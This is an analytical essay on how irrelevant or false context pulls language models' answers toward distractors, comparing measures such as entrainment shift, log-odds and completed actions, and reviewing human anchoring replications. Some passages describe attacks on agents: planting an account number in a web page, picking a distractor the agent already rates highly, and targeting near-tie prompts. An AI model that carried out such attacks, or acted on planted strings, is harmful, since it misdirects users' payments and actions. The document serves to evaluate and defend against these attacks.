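Post-training can change which parts of a model matter. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how an irrelevant number pulls a model's numerical answers towards it. Before each of 100 multiple-choice questions, they placed a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low or a high number. The control prompts had a string of X's in place of the number. They ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated effect on the gap between the correct option and the option that matched the number. A set of top-ranked connections is called a circuit.

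Owusu and colleagues found that, within each of the four models they tested, circuits found with low numbers worked almost as well for high numbers, and vice versa. Circuits transferred less reliably between base and instruction-tuned versions, mainly when the circuits were small and the numbers were low. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of connections accounted for 92% of a low number's effect on the gap, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version accounted for 29%. Circuits for high numbers often transferred well, and circuits from the other version did much better overall than random connections. Still, the heads found in a base model may not be the important ones in the tuned version that runs an agent.

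Nearly all of this work used models of 7B to 9B parameters, so it can't explain a trend across sizes. It shows that certain heads are responsible for the effect in models of about that size. A larger model might have more such heads, stronger ones, or other components that counteract them less, and masking heads in one model can't distinguish these possibilities. These heads may also be the wrong ones to study, because Zheng and Shi and Liu and Chu trained their masks on true statements of the same kind as the query, while the trend that most needs explaining involves random words.

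A better test would measure how much each head contributes to the shift at every size of Pythia. If the two-process explanation is right, contributions in favor of the distractor should grow with size for both false statements and random words, while contributions against it should grow only for false statements.

### Repetition as a good guess

A word that has appeared once in a document is much more likely than usual to appear again. Kenneth Church measured this in news articles in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000). Suppose a name appears in a fraction $p$ of articles. If mentions were independent, the chance of two mentions would be about $p^2$. Church found that for a name like "Noriega" it is closer to $p/2$. Once the name has appeared, the chance of seeing it again is therefore about one half, even if the name is rare overall.

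Engineers working on speech recognition had already put this regularity to use. In 1990, Kuhn and De Mori proposed the cache language model, which mixes a general prediction with a count of recent words. In its simplest form:

$$p(w) = \lambda \, p_{\text{general}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{n_K(w)}{K}$$

Here $n_K(w)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs among the last $K$ words, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. Such a model shows entrainment by design. It raises the probability of every recent word, relevant or not, because this improves predictions on average.

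Training a modern language model also rewards accurate prediction, so it should produce the same tendency, and a larger model might learn it more fully. On this view, random words affect larger models more because those models are better at prediction. This looks like a fault only because the test prompts place a word where no ordinary writer would, followed by an unrelated question.

A rough calculation suggests that the size of the effect is plausible. If a word has a 50% chance of recurring within the next 500 words, its chance at any one position is about 1 in 700. In the five models that Niu and colleagues tested, a random word's average probability after one mention was between about 1 in 430 and 1 in 100. These averages are higher than 1 in 700, but a few words with large probabilities could dominate them, and words may tend to recur soon after their first mention. The calculation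 also ignores grammar and meaning. "Telescope" almost never follows "The capital of Germany is", however recently it appeared, so an ideal predictor would give it a probability well below its average rate in that position.

Researchers could test this explanation by finding places in ordinary documents where an earlier mention has raised a model's probability for a word, then counting how often that word comes next. If the explanation is right, words given a 1% chance should come next about 1% of the time, and larger models' probabilities should match the observed rates more closely. If the probabilities are too high, especially where the sentence rules the word out, the excess is a copying error. None of the entrainment studies reports this test.

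Recurrence can't easily explain why false statements lose their influence. A document that names Munich as Germany's capital is quite likely to do so again, so a better predictor should, if anything, copy the claim more. The explanation would still need some role for stored knowledge or a change in induction. Even if the boost turns out to be accurate for ordinary text, that accuracy offers little protection in an attack, because an attacker who plants an account number in a web page exploits the fact that recently mentioned strings are usually worth repeating.

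### A wider spread of logits

Suppose a larger model's logits were exactly those of a smaller model multiplied by 1.5. Every entrainment shift would be 1.5 times as large, even though the model treated context the same way. The gold-distractor gap would grow by the same factor, so the distractor would be no closer to outscoring the gold answer. We can roughly check this explanation by comparing the shift with the gap before any context is added. The figures below come from the measurements of Kukreja and colleagues, and each cell runs from the smallest model to the largest.

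| Family and context | Gap without context | Entrainment shift | Shift as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, irrelevant | 6.30 to 10.40 | 3.02 to 4.61 | 48% to 44% |
| Cerebras-GPT, random | 6.27 to 10.42 | 0.82 to 1.97 | 13% to 19% |
| Pythia, irrelevant | 8.82 to 10.96 | 2.09 to 2.72 | 24% to 25% |
| Pythia, random | 8.49 to 11.28 | 1.68 to 2.78 | 20% to 25% |

For irrelevant sentences, the growth with size almost disappears. The shift grew roughly in line with the gap in both families, so a wider logit scale could account for all of the growth. The evidence that larger models are more easily swayed by irrelevant sentences, the most common kind of stray text in an agent's input, is therefore weaker than Kukreja and colleagues suggest. For random words, some growth remains in both families. A wider scale can't explain why the effect of false statements fell, because it predicts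 larger shifts for every kind of context.

The gap is an imperfect measure of spread because it also widens when a larger model knows more facts, which raises the gold token's logit in particular. The standard deviation of all the logits would be a better measure. The distractor's rank would be better still, since multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. If spread were the whole explanation, a random word mentioned in the context would reach the same rank at every model size.

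The anchoring experiment shows that raw logits can be misleading. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a high number narrowed the gap between the correct option and the matching one by 1.41 logits, more than four times the 0.31 in the base model. Yet it moved the instruction-tuned model's average answer by only 2.3% of the range of options, about half the base model's 4.2%.

### More training text

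Differences in the amount of training text can't fully explain these trends, because the same trends appeared in Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same amount. But more training could still strengthen the copying of stray words.

Pythia's developers released copies of each model saved at many points during training. Measuring the random-word shift in successive copies of one model would show the effect of more training with size held fixed. If the shift rises steadily, the amount of training text matters independently of model size.

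Current models give some reason to suspect that longer training strengthens this kind of copying. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as were used to train the largest Cerebras-GPT model. Llama's random-word shift was twice as large, although it has fewer parameters. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different sets of questions and the models differ in many other ways. But if long training does strengthen this kind of copying, a small model trained on trillions of tokens could be as prone to it as a large one, and an operator would gain no protection by choosing a smaller model for an agent.

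## Choosing a measure that reflects real errors

Measured by the entrainment shift, a random word affects the largest Cerebras-GPT model more than twice as much as the smallest. But in the same published logits, the typical odds of that word over the right answer are about one-fifteenth as high in the largest model as in the smallest. An operator who looked only at the shift would conclude that the largest model is riskier, which the logits don't support.

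### The Cerebras-GPT results as odds

Kukreja and colleagues list the average gold-distractor gap with and without each type of context. They do not convert the gaps to odds, but raising $e$ to the power of the gap does so:

| Added context | Model | Gap without context | Gap with context | Odds with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 111M | 6.27 | 5.54 | 255 to 1 for the right answer |
| Random | 13B | 10.42 | 8.24 | 3,790 to 1 for the right answer |
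| Irrelevant | 111M | 6.30 | 3.33 | 28 to 1 for the right answer |
| Irrelevant | 13B | 10.40 | 5.96 | 388 to 1 for the right answer |
| Related | 111M | 1.62 | −4.09 | 60 to 1 for the distractor |
| Related | 13B | 4.93 | 4.37 | 79 to 1 for the right answer |
| Counterfactual | 111M | 0.97 | −5.53 | 252 to 1 for the distractor |
| Counterfactual | 13B | 2.10 | 1.03 | 2.8 to 1 for the right answer |

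A random word divides the odds for the right answer by about 2.1 in the 111M model and by 8.8 in the 13B model. The larger model's odds fall by a greater factor, but they start at about 33,500 to 1, compared with 530 to 1 in the smaller model, so the larger model is still further from making a mistake.

The false statement is the most dangerous context for the 13B model, even though it narrows the gap between the right answer and the distractor by only 1.07 logits, compared with 2.18 for the random word and 4.44 for the irrelevant sentence. This is because its distractor was already a plausible answer. Without any added text, the right answer leads distractors like "Munich", a German city, by only 2.10 logits, but it leads "telescope" by more than 10.

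How far a context shifts a model therefore doesn't determine how close the model ends up to an error. An attacker who can choose the wrong target would do best to pick one that the agent already rates almost as highly as the right target, such as a file with a similar name or another account in the same customer's records.

### Adding the same number to every logit

The entrainment shift can change when no probability has changed. If some constant $a$ is added to every logit, softmax gives the same result as before:

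$$\frac{e^{\ell(t)+a}}{\sum_v e^{\ell(v)+a}} = \frac{e^{a}\,e^{\ell(t)}}{e^{a}\sum_v e^{\ell(v)}} = p(t)$$

If a passage raises all of a model's logits by 3, every token has an entrainment shift of 3, even tokens the passage never mentioned, but the model behaves exactly as it did without the passage. The gold-distractor gap does not change, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the raw logit a "somewhat unprincipled" measure for this reason, though they add that it tends to work in practice.

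Added context can plausibly cause this kind of common movement. A model computes each logit by multiplying a learned vector for the token, its output embedding, with a vector $h$ that represents the text so far. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, point out that the average logit is then

$$\bar{\ell} = \mu \cdot h$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the output embeddings. New text changes $h$, so the average logit can move whenever $\mu$ is not zero. Ordinary training does nothing to stop it. The standard training loss depends only on probabilities, and *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) notes that monitoring it cannot reveal a common drift. Some developers add a penalty, called z-loss, that does respond to the drift.

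Stollenwerk and colleagues propose subtracting the mean output embedding, $\mu$, from every output embedding during training, which keeps the average logit at zero and leaves all probabilities unchanged. Doing the same to a finished model might make its entrainment shifts look quite different, even though its outputs would be the same.

Published results contain hints of such drift. When Niu and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence before questions about currencies, the correct token's logit in Llama-3.1-8B fell by 2.48 on average. If every other logit stayed fixed, a fall of that size would divide a token's odds by about 12, but the correct token's average probability fell only from 0.19 to 0.18. Averaging over many prompts may explain part of the mismatch, but the logits of competing tokens probably fell too. In that case, the raw shift in the logits of the irrelevant sentence's own words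 would understate how much the sentence promoted them.

A drift shared by all logits is unlikely to explain the growing random-word shift in Cerebras-GPT, because it would also have moved the gold token's logit, which changed by no more than 0.28 in any of the seven models. For new measurements, subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary before computing the shift removes any shared drift, but not differences of scale between models, which *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes as common.

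### When the starting point moves

The entrainment shift is the difference between a token's score with and without the mention, so it can shrink because the mention had less effect or because the token already scored higher without it. For false statements in Cerebras-GPT, higher scores without context account for about a third of the fall in the shift between the 111M and 13B models. If the comparison stops at the 6.7B model, where the false answer's logit without context was 7.66, the share is 58%.

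Part of the apparent resistance to misinformation comes from a higher logit for the wrong answer before the model has read any misinformation. This is not necessarily harmful, since the right answer's logit also rose, but the shift contains no information about the right answer.

The same models look worse when measured by the gap after the false statement, which was −5.53, −3.38, −2.35, −0.27, −0.95, −0.11 and 1.03 from smallest to largest. On average, the six models up to 6.7B still favored the false answer, and only the 13B model favored the true one. "Four times more resistant" correctly describes the shift but omits that most of the models still preferred the false answer.

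Measuring the change in the gap does not solve this problem, because that is also a difference from a starting point. The simplest remedy is to report the gaps with and without context side by side.

### Averages and near-ties

An average gap can look safe even when some questions are close to a tie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap after a random word was 8.33 logits, or about 4,100 to 1 in favor of the right answer. Niu and colleagues also list average probabilities for the same prompts, 0.34 for the correct token and 0.0035 for the random word, a ratio of only 96 to 1. The ratios can differ this much because the average gap describes a typical prompt, while a few prompts in which the random word became fairly likely can dominate its average probability, and an attacker would look for those prompts.

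The average gap varies widely with the type of question. With a related fact in the context, the same model's average gap was 8.68 (5,900 to 1) for questions about a country's largest city, but 0.97 (2.6 to 1) for questions about the color of a fruit's inside. With an average that small, the model probably got many of the individual fruit questions wrong.

The spread around the average could reverse the comparison between the two Cerebras-GPT models. Suppose the gaps after a random word follow a bell curve around the published averages, with a standard deviation of 2 logits in the 111M model and 4 in the 13B model. The random word would score higher than the right answer in about 0.3% of prompts in the small model and 2% in the large one, despite the large model's much better average. These standard deviations are invented. Kukreja and colleagues' tables contain only averages, which aren't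 enough to determine which model would make more errors.

Some averages also leave out prompts by design. Zheng and Shi evaluated only prompts in which the added fact narrowed the gap by at least half a logit. Of their 2,280 test prompts, 1,722 met this condition, but fewer than half of those that asked about attributes did. Their average narrowing of 3.86 logits therefore covers only prompts where the effect occurred, and the average over all prompts would be smaller.

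A test should therefore report the share of prompts in which the distractor beats the correct answer and the share in which it comes close, for instance with a gap below 1. Prompts that start with a small gap deserve separate analysis, since a modest shift is enough to change the answer.

### Whether the opposite trends survive

In Cerebras-GPT, the change in the gap follows the same trends as the entrainment shift. The fitted exponents are negative for false statements (−0.392) and related facts (−0.514), and positive for irrelevant sentences (+0.100) and random words (+0.266). None of the 95% intervals includes zero.

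Pythia's fits are weaker. Kukreja and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.01 as strong evidence for a power law. Pythia's p-values for the change in the gap are above that threshold, at 0.033 for irrelevant sentences and 0.021 for random words. However, these fits seem to be based on the preprint's inconsistent gap columns.

Recomputing the gap from the gold and distractor columns makes these two trends stronger. Random words narrow the gap by 1.39 logits in the 410M model and 2.42 in the 12B model, with an exponent of about +0.17 and a p-value near 0.006. Irrelevant sentences narrow it by 1.76 and 2.37 logits in the same two models, with an exponent of +0.09 and a p-value near 0.003. The results for the other two types become less regular. The narrowing after a related fact rises and falls with model size, and false statements appear to widen the gap in the three largest models, which no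 power law of this form can describe. Until the source of the inconsistency is clear, the Pythia results are better evidence for the direction of the trends for unrelated text than for any particular exponent.

The gap that remains after the context is added is larger in the largest model than in the smallest for all four types of context, in both families, so this measure shows no opposite trends. The claim that models get worse with scale is true of how much the context moves them, but the published averages give no sign that larger models err more often.

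### Extending the curve to much larger models

If the shift keeps growing with Cerebras-GPT's exponent of 0.217 for random words, a model 100 times larger would have a shift $100^{0.217} \approx 2.7$ times as large. Starting from the 13B model, that means a shift of about 5.4 logits at 1.3 trillion parameters. There are several reasons not to rely on this extrapolation when assessing a current model.

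The factor is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.9 to 3.9 across the exponent's 95% interval, and Pythia's exponent gives 2.1. The growth measured between 2.7B and 13B, where the Cerebras-GPT curve flattens, gives 1.4.

Even if the power laws held, they would not predict more errors in larger models. Extrapolating the gap without context and the amount by which a random word narrows it gives a remaining gap of about 10.6 logits at 1.3 trillion parameters, compared with 8.24 at 13B. Extrapolating the remaining gap directly gives 12.5. Both estimates imply fewer errors than at 13B, but they differ by a factor of nearly seven in the odds, even though they are for the same quantity in the same hypothetical model.

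Trends in model behavior can also reverse as models grow. On six of the 11 Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, performance had fallen with model size but rose when Jason Wei and colleagues tested a larger model. That model had only about twice as many parameters as the largest one tested before, though its training used about five times the computation. The researchers suggest that models gain the ability to follow a misleading cue in the task at medium size, and the ability to ignore it only when they are larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the opposite pattern on a prompt-injection task, where models first improved with size and then got worse.

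Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Trends also depended on details of the setup. Results on one set of commonsense questions rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another that differed in, for example, the number of answer choices. A better measure reduces this irregularity, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the literature that it can't eliminate it. An operator who wants to know how a trillion-parameter model responds to stray text therefore has to test that model.

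### From a logit to an action

The available measures can be ranked by how closely they track harm:

| Measure | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Entrainment shift | A mention raised one token's raw score in one model | Any change in probability, or a fair comparison between models |
| Log-odds, with and without context | How the context changed the odds between two chosen answers | Whether some third answer wins, or why the odds changed |
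| Emitted answer | How often the output changes, and to what | How close the unchanged cases came, or what an agent would do next |
| Completed action | Whether the agent did what the attacker wanted in the tested setup | The cause, or the risk for other agents and tasks |

The gold-distractor gap is the log-odds between the two answers, and it is the best of the measures that need access to the model's scores. It can detect effects too small to change any answer. In their advice on experiments that replace parts of a model's internal computation, Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. They also warn that it can improve or worsen for the wrong reason. General disruption to a model pushes its probabilities closer together, which narrows a wide gap even if nothing favored the distractor specifically. Checking each token's log-probability separately helps to distinguish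 this disruption from a specific shift toward the distractor.

Probabilities are easier to interpret than logits, but the same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on where it started. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Recording both the difference in logits and the difference in probabilities takes little extra effort. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports both because the probability difference always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts.

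Tool arguments usually span several tokens, so the comparison has to cover the whole string. The log-odds between two account numbers is the total log-probability of one minus the total log-probability of the other. The average log-probability per token, which Liu and Chu use, can mislead here. For example, a ten-token address might have a first token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and nine others that are almost certain once the first is in place. The average corresponds to a probability of about 50% per token, yet the model would produce the address only about once in a thousand attempts.

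Liu and Chu's own results show how poorly a score of this kind can predict mistakes. They put a true but unhelpful sentence before factual questions, measured how much the sentence's average log-probability rose, and separately let each model answer freely:

| Model | Rise in log-probability per token | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 2.42 | 61.5% | 7.8% |
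| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 2.32 | 84.8% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 2.11 | 80.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 2.14 | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 1.67 | 71.0% | 56.9% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.48 | 84.7% | 85.4% |

The base and instruction-tuned versions of each model have nearly the same entrainment score, but they lose very different amounts of accuracy. For Gemma, the base version loses 54 percentage points and the instruction-tuned version loses 9. The entrainment score is therefore almost useless for predicting which of these models the sentence would mislead.

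Accuracy can also mislead, because a model can answer wrongly without repeating the distractor. When Liu and Chu gave the instruction-tuned Gemma model its own earlier answer as context, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 53.2%, although that text introduced no new competing answer. Something else must have caused much of the loss, perhaps a change in how the model phrased its replies, since scoring relied on string matching. A security test should therefore count outputs that contain the planted string separately from wrong outputs.

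The correct answer can also rank below a word that nobody inserted into the context. Without added context, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct token an average probability of only 0.38, so most of the probability belonged to other tokens, some of them acceptable answers. Niu and colleagues found that requiring the correct token to rank first gave unstable results, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the top three or top ten. This measure is reasonable for studying what a model knows but too lenient for an agent, which has to act on a single answer, such as the account that should receive a payment.

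Whether the action was completed is the only measure that accounts for everything between the model's output and the harm. The surrounding software may reject a malformed argument, the agent may notice the mistake at the next step, or a person may have to approve the payment. This measure is also the slowest and most expensive, and it doesn't show how close a failed attack came to succeeding. Where the model's scores are available, recording the log-odds when the agent fills in the argument provides that information.

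## What human anchoring research found and what failed to replicate

When an experimenter asks people to consider a number before they estimate something, their estimates reliably move towards it. When the number is only present in the surroundings, small studies reported a similar effect, but large ones have found little or none. Psychologists called both effects "anchoring", and the strong evidence for the first may have made the second seem more credible than it was. Researchers testing whether stray text influences a language model could make the same mistake.

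### The two-step task and the anchoring index

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They spun the wheel in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10, and 45 among people who saw 65.

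The number on the wheel is the anchor. Many later experiments kept the same two steps, a comparison with the anchor followed by an estimate. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a measure for such experiments, the anchoring index:

$$I = \frac{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{high}}$ and $A_{\text{low}}$ are the two anchors, and $M_{\text{high}}$ and $M_{\text{low}}$ are the median estimates of the people who received them. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference to the medians, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

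Psychologists more often report Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. An effect can look large on one measure and small on the other, because $d$ depends on how much people's answers vary, while the index depends on how far apart the experimenter set the anchors.

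### Large replications of the standard effect

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, retested 13 well-known psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. For anchoring, they used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions but left out the comparison step. Participants instead read a hint, such as that San Francisco is either more than 1,500 miles or less than 6,000 miles from New York, and then gave an estimate. The indices below use average estimates instead of medians.

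| Quantity | Low and high anchor | Average estimates | Index | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

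All four effects were statistically significant in each of the 36 samples. They were larger than the original figure of 0.93, but the comparison is rough because that figure averages 15 questions and comes from a different experimental design.

The hints were true, so someone who doesn't know how many babies are born each day learns something from hearing that the number is below 50,000. These results therefore show that people rely heavily on a number presented as relevant, not that an irrelevant number sways them.

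Two background cues had no detectable effect on the same participants. In one earlier study, a faint picture of $100 bills behind the questions had made people more supportive of the existing social system ($d$ = 0.80). In another, photographs that included American flags had made people's political views more conservative ($d$ = 0.50). When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiments, they found effects of −0.02 and 0.03. Both original experiments had seemed to show that incidental material can change a judgment, though neither concerned anchoring.

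### Numbers that are merely present

In 2008 Critcher and Gilovich reported that people's judgments could be shifted by an incidental anchor, a number they are not asked to consider. They varied the number on a football player's jersey (54 or 94), the name of a restaurant (Studio 17 or Studio 97) and the name of a new phone (P17 or P97). In the phone experiment, 207 participants predicted what share of sales would come from the United States. The average prediction was 58.1% for the P97 and 51.9% for the P17 ($d$ = 0.30, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.58).

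In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the phone experiment with 6,826 people, asking each about sales in their own region. The average answers were 49.87% and 48.98%, and $d$ was 0.04, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.09. Dividing the difference in averages by the 80-point difference between the numbers in the phones' names gives an index of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 in the original study.

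The original experimenters used paper questionnaires in case the number keys on a keyboard acted as anchors. Klein and colleagues therefore used paper at 11 sites, where 1,112 participants showed an effect of −0.01. The full replication doesn't rule out a small effect, but the top of its interval corresponds to a difference of only about two percentage points.

Sample size helps explain how the original result could mislead. With 207 participants, an experiment has roughly a 58% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, but only about a 6% chance of detecting one of 0.04. If the true effect is that small, a study of this size can reach statistical significance only by overestimating it several times.

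Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, used Critcher and Gilovich's method in three studies of price estimates. They found no significant effect of incidental anchors but a robust effect of standard ones. The effect of standard anchors shows that their methods could detect anchoring, which makes the null result for incidental anchors more informative. They concluded that anchoring requires people to think explicitly about the number.

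One meta-analysis, a statistical summary of the published studies, had given a more favorable result. It estimated the effect of incidental anchors at 0.40 even after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish only significant results. Replication Index's blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reanalyzed the same studies plus one more, using the test that supported each study's main claim. Smaller studies had reported larger effects, a pattern that publication bias would produce, and the corrected estimate was close to zero. About 73% of the published tests were significant, but the post's statistical model estimated that only 6% of all tests would have been significant if researchers had published every result, compared with the 5% expected by chance alone.

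One of the stronger results in that reanalysis comes from auctions of 1,477 classic cars, where the price of one car influenced the price of the next ($d$ of about 0.2). But bidders had probably paid attention to the previous price, which was for the same kind of product, so it was much more relevant than the number on a football jersey.

Experiments by Ongchoco and colleagues provide stronger evidence of anchoring. According to a summary on MindBlog (2023), participants typed a distorted two-digit number, such as 29 or 92, supposedly to prove that they were human. They then took a virtual walk and made a judgment, such as estimating an item's value. Higher numbers led to higher answers, but the effect weakened or disappeared if the walk passed through a doorway. Typing a number requires more attention than reading a phone's name, which could explain why these experiments found an effect.

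However, *Evidence that publication bias contaminated studies on visual event boundaries* (Francis, 2024) argues that these results are too consistent. All seven experiments found both anchoring without a doorway and significantly weaker anchoring with one, although each had only a modest chance of finding both with its sample. With a hypothetical 60% chance per experiment, all seven would succeed about 3% of the time.

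In *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021) tried to separate the effect of a number from the effect of its meaning. In five experiments with 493 participants, neither a number alone nor phrases meant to evoke related ideas without a number produced an anchoring effect. They concluded that anchoring needs both a number and the ideas related to it.

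### Numbers shown too briefly to notice

Two studies reported anchoring from subliminal numbers, which appear too briefly for people to notice. Mussweiler and Englich (2005) found it when participants took their time, while Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen (2006) found it only under time pressure. In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021) repeated both experiments with larger samples and a preregistered plan, published before they collected data.

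In the first replication, 165 participants watched flickering letters before estimating the price of a mid-range car. Either 10,000 or 40,000 flashed among the letters for 33 milliseconds at a time. People shown the high number gave slightly lower estimates on average ($d$ = −0.15), whereas the original experiments had found a combined effect of 0.69. Some participants could detect the numbers, so the display was not fully subliminal. Noticing the numbers might be expected to strengthen anchoring, but the researchers acknowledge that people who notice an anchor may overcorrect for it.

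The second replication flashed the number 10 or 90 for 17 milliseconds before 170 participants estimated the chance of an outbreak of lung plague in India. The original effect under time pressure was 0.87, but the replication found effects of 0.10 with time pressure and 0.23 without it, neither significantly different from zero. Because of the pandemic, Röseler and colleagues had to test 59 people online, where they couldn't check how long the numbers stayed on the screen. The interval for the two replications combined is −0.21 to 0.22, so a small effect remains possible.

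### Random numbers and prices

In a 2003 study, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the highest price they would pay. People whose digits were in the top fifth offered between 2.16 and 3.03 times as much as those in the bottom fifth. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that later studies of anchors and prices have had inconsistent results.

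In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) made it obvious that the anchor was random. Each of 316 participants received a bottle of wine and rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between 0 and 9.90 euros. The experimenters asked each participant whether they would sell the wine at that price, then asked for the lowest price they would accept. The payment rules rewarded an honest answer.

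The fifth of participants with the highest rolls asked for only 1.07 times as much as the fifth with the lowest. Each additional euro in the rolled price raised the minimum selling price by about 2 cents, with an interval from −10 to +14 cents. Even at the top of that interval, selling prices would differ by only about 1.40 euros across the whole range of rolls, far less than the doubling or tripling in the 2003 study.

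These participants had to consider the number, so explicit attention is not always enough to produce anchoring. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest two reasons for their result: people may already know roughly what a bottle of wine is worth to them, and the participants knew that the die roll contained no information about its value. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman's wheel also appeared random.

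### Fifty years of results combined

The broadest summary of this research is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one. It estimates an overall Hedges' $g$, a version of $d$ adjusted for small samples, of 0.825 (interval 0.765 to 0.884). The effect remains large after corrections for what the paper calls extensive publication bias.

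The results vary widely around the average, and about 94% of that variation is beyond what chance differences between samples would explain. The meta-analysis found reduced or null effects for incidental anchors, random numbers and anchors from a different dimension, such as a length presented before people estimate a weight. Incentives and attempts to counteract the bias were also associated with smaller effects. A preprint of the work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, in which anchors from a different dimension again had less effect but incentives made no difference.

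"Anchoring" therefore covers several effects of unequal strength. The large, well-replicated effect involves numbers that people compare with the quantity they are estimating, so the figure of 0.825 is almost no evidence about the effect of the number on a jersey. Similarly, a large average effect of "distracting context" on language models could come entirely from false or related statements and be little evidence of how arbitrary strings affect them.

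### Why susceptibility is hard to measure

An effect that is reliable for groups can be useless for comparing individuals. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*, collected 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people from 96 studies. One of their scores for an individual answer is:

$$s = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{anchor}}{\text{true value} - \text{anchor}}$$

A score of 0 means the person repeated the anchor, and 1 means the answer was correct. For example, someone who sees an anchor of 45,000 feet for Mount Everest, which is about 29,000 feet high, and answers 37,000 scores 0.5. But someone who would have guessed 37,000 without the anchor gets the same score, so the score reflects prior knowledge as well as susceptibility to anchoring.

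Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, found that most tasks measure a person's susceptibility to anchoring with very low reliability. These tasks therefore give little evidence that susceptibility is a stable trait, which would make people who move strongly towards the anchor on one question tend to do so on others. In the few cases where reliability was acceptable, they doubted that the scores measured anchoring. This may explain why studies linking anchoring to intelligence or personality often contradict each other.

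Anchoring can have a strong average effect even when measures of each person's susceptibility are unreliable. If an anchor raises everyone's estimate by about the same amount, the effect is easy to detect, but the differences between people are mostly noise. Rankings of language models could have the same problem. A model that resists one set of distracting prompts might do poorly on another, so a ranking is weak evidence until it holds on a second set.

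### Four theories and the evidence against them

Psychologists still don't agree on how to explain anchoring. The oldest explanation, insufficient adjustment, is that people start at the anchor and move away in steps until they reach a plausible value. Someone who thinks Chicago could have between 1.5 and 3.5 million people would stop near 1.5 million after a low anchor and near 3.5 million after a high one.

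Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a formula. If a person moves a distance $k$ at each step, pauses for time $p$ between steps and takes at most $n$ steps, the total adjustment after time $t$ is:

$$\text{adjustment}(t) = k \cdot \min\!\left(\left\lfloor \frac{t}{p} \right\rfloor,\, n\right)$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps. With steps of 100 kilometers, pauses of two seconds and at most five steps, a person would have moved 200 kilometers from the anchor after five seconds and 500 after ten. People who are rushed should therefore give answers closer to the anchor.

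Four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no such effect, but they are not equally strong tests. In the first, 180 people were asked to estimate the lengths of 30 rivers, some with a limit of about two minutes. Most of those with the limit completed 12 to 17 rivers in a median of 124 seconds, while those without it took a median of 266 seconds for nearly all 30. Both groups spent roughly nine seconds on each river and reported similar time pressure. The other three studies limited the time for each question, but one found no anchoring and another found it only in part. The best evidence against the model is the fourth study, which used classic anchoring questions and found anchoring but no effect of time.

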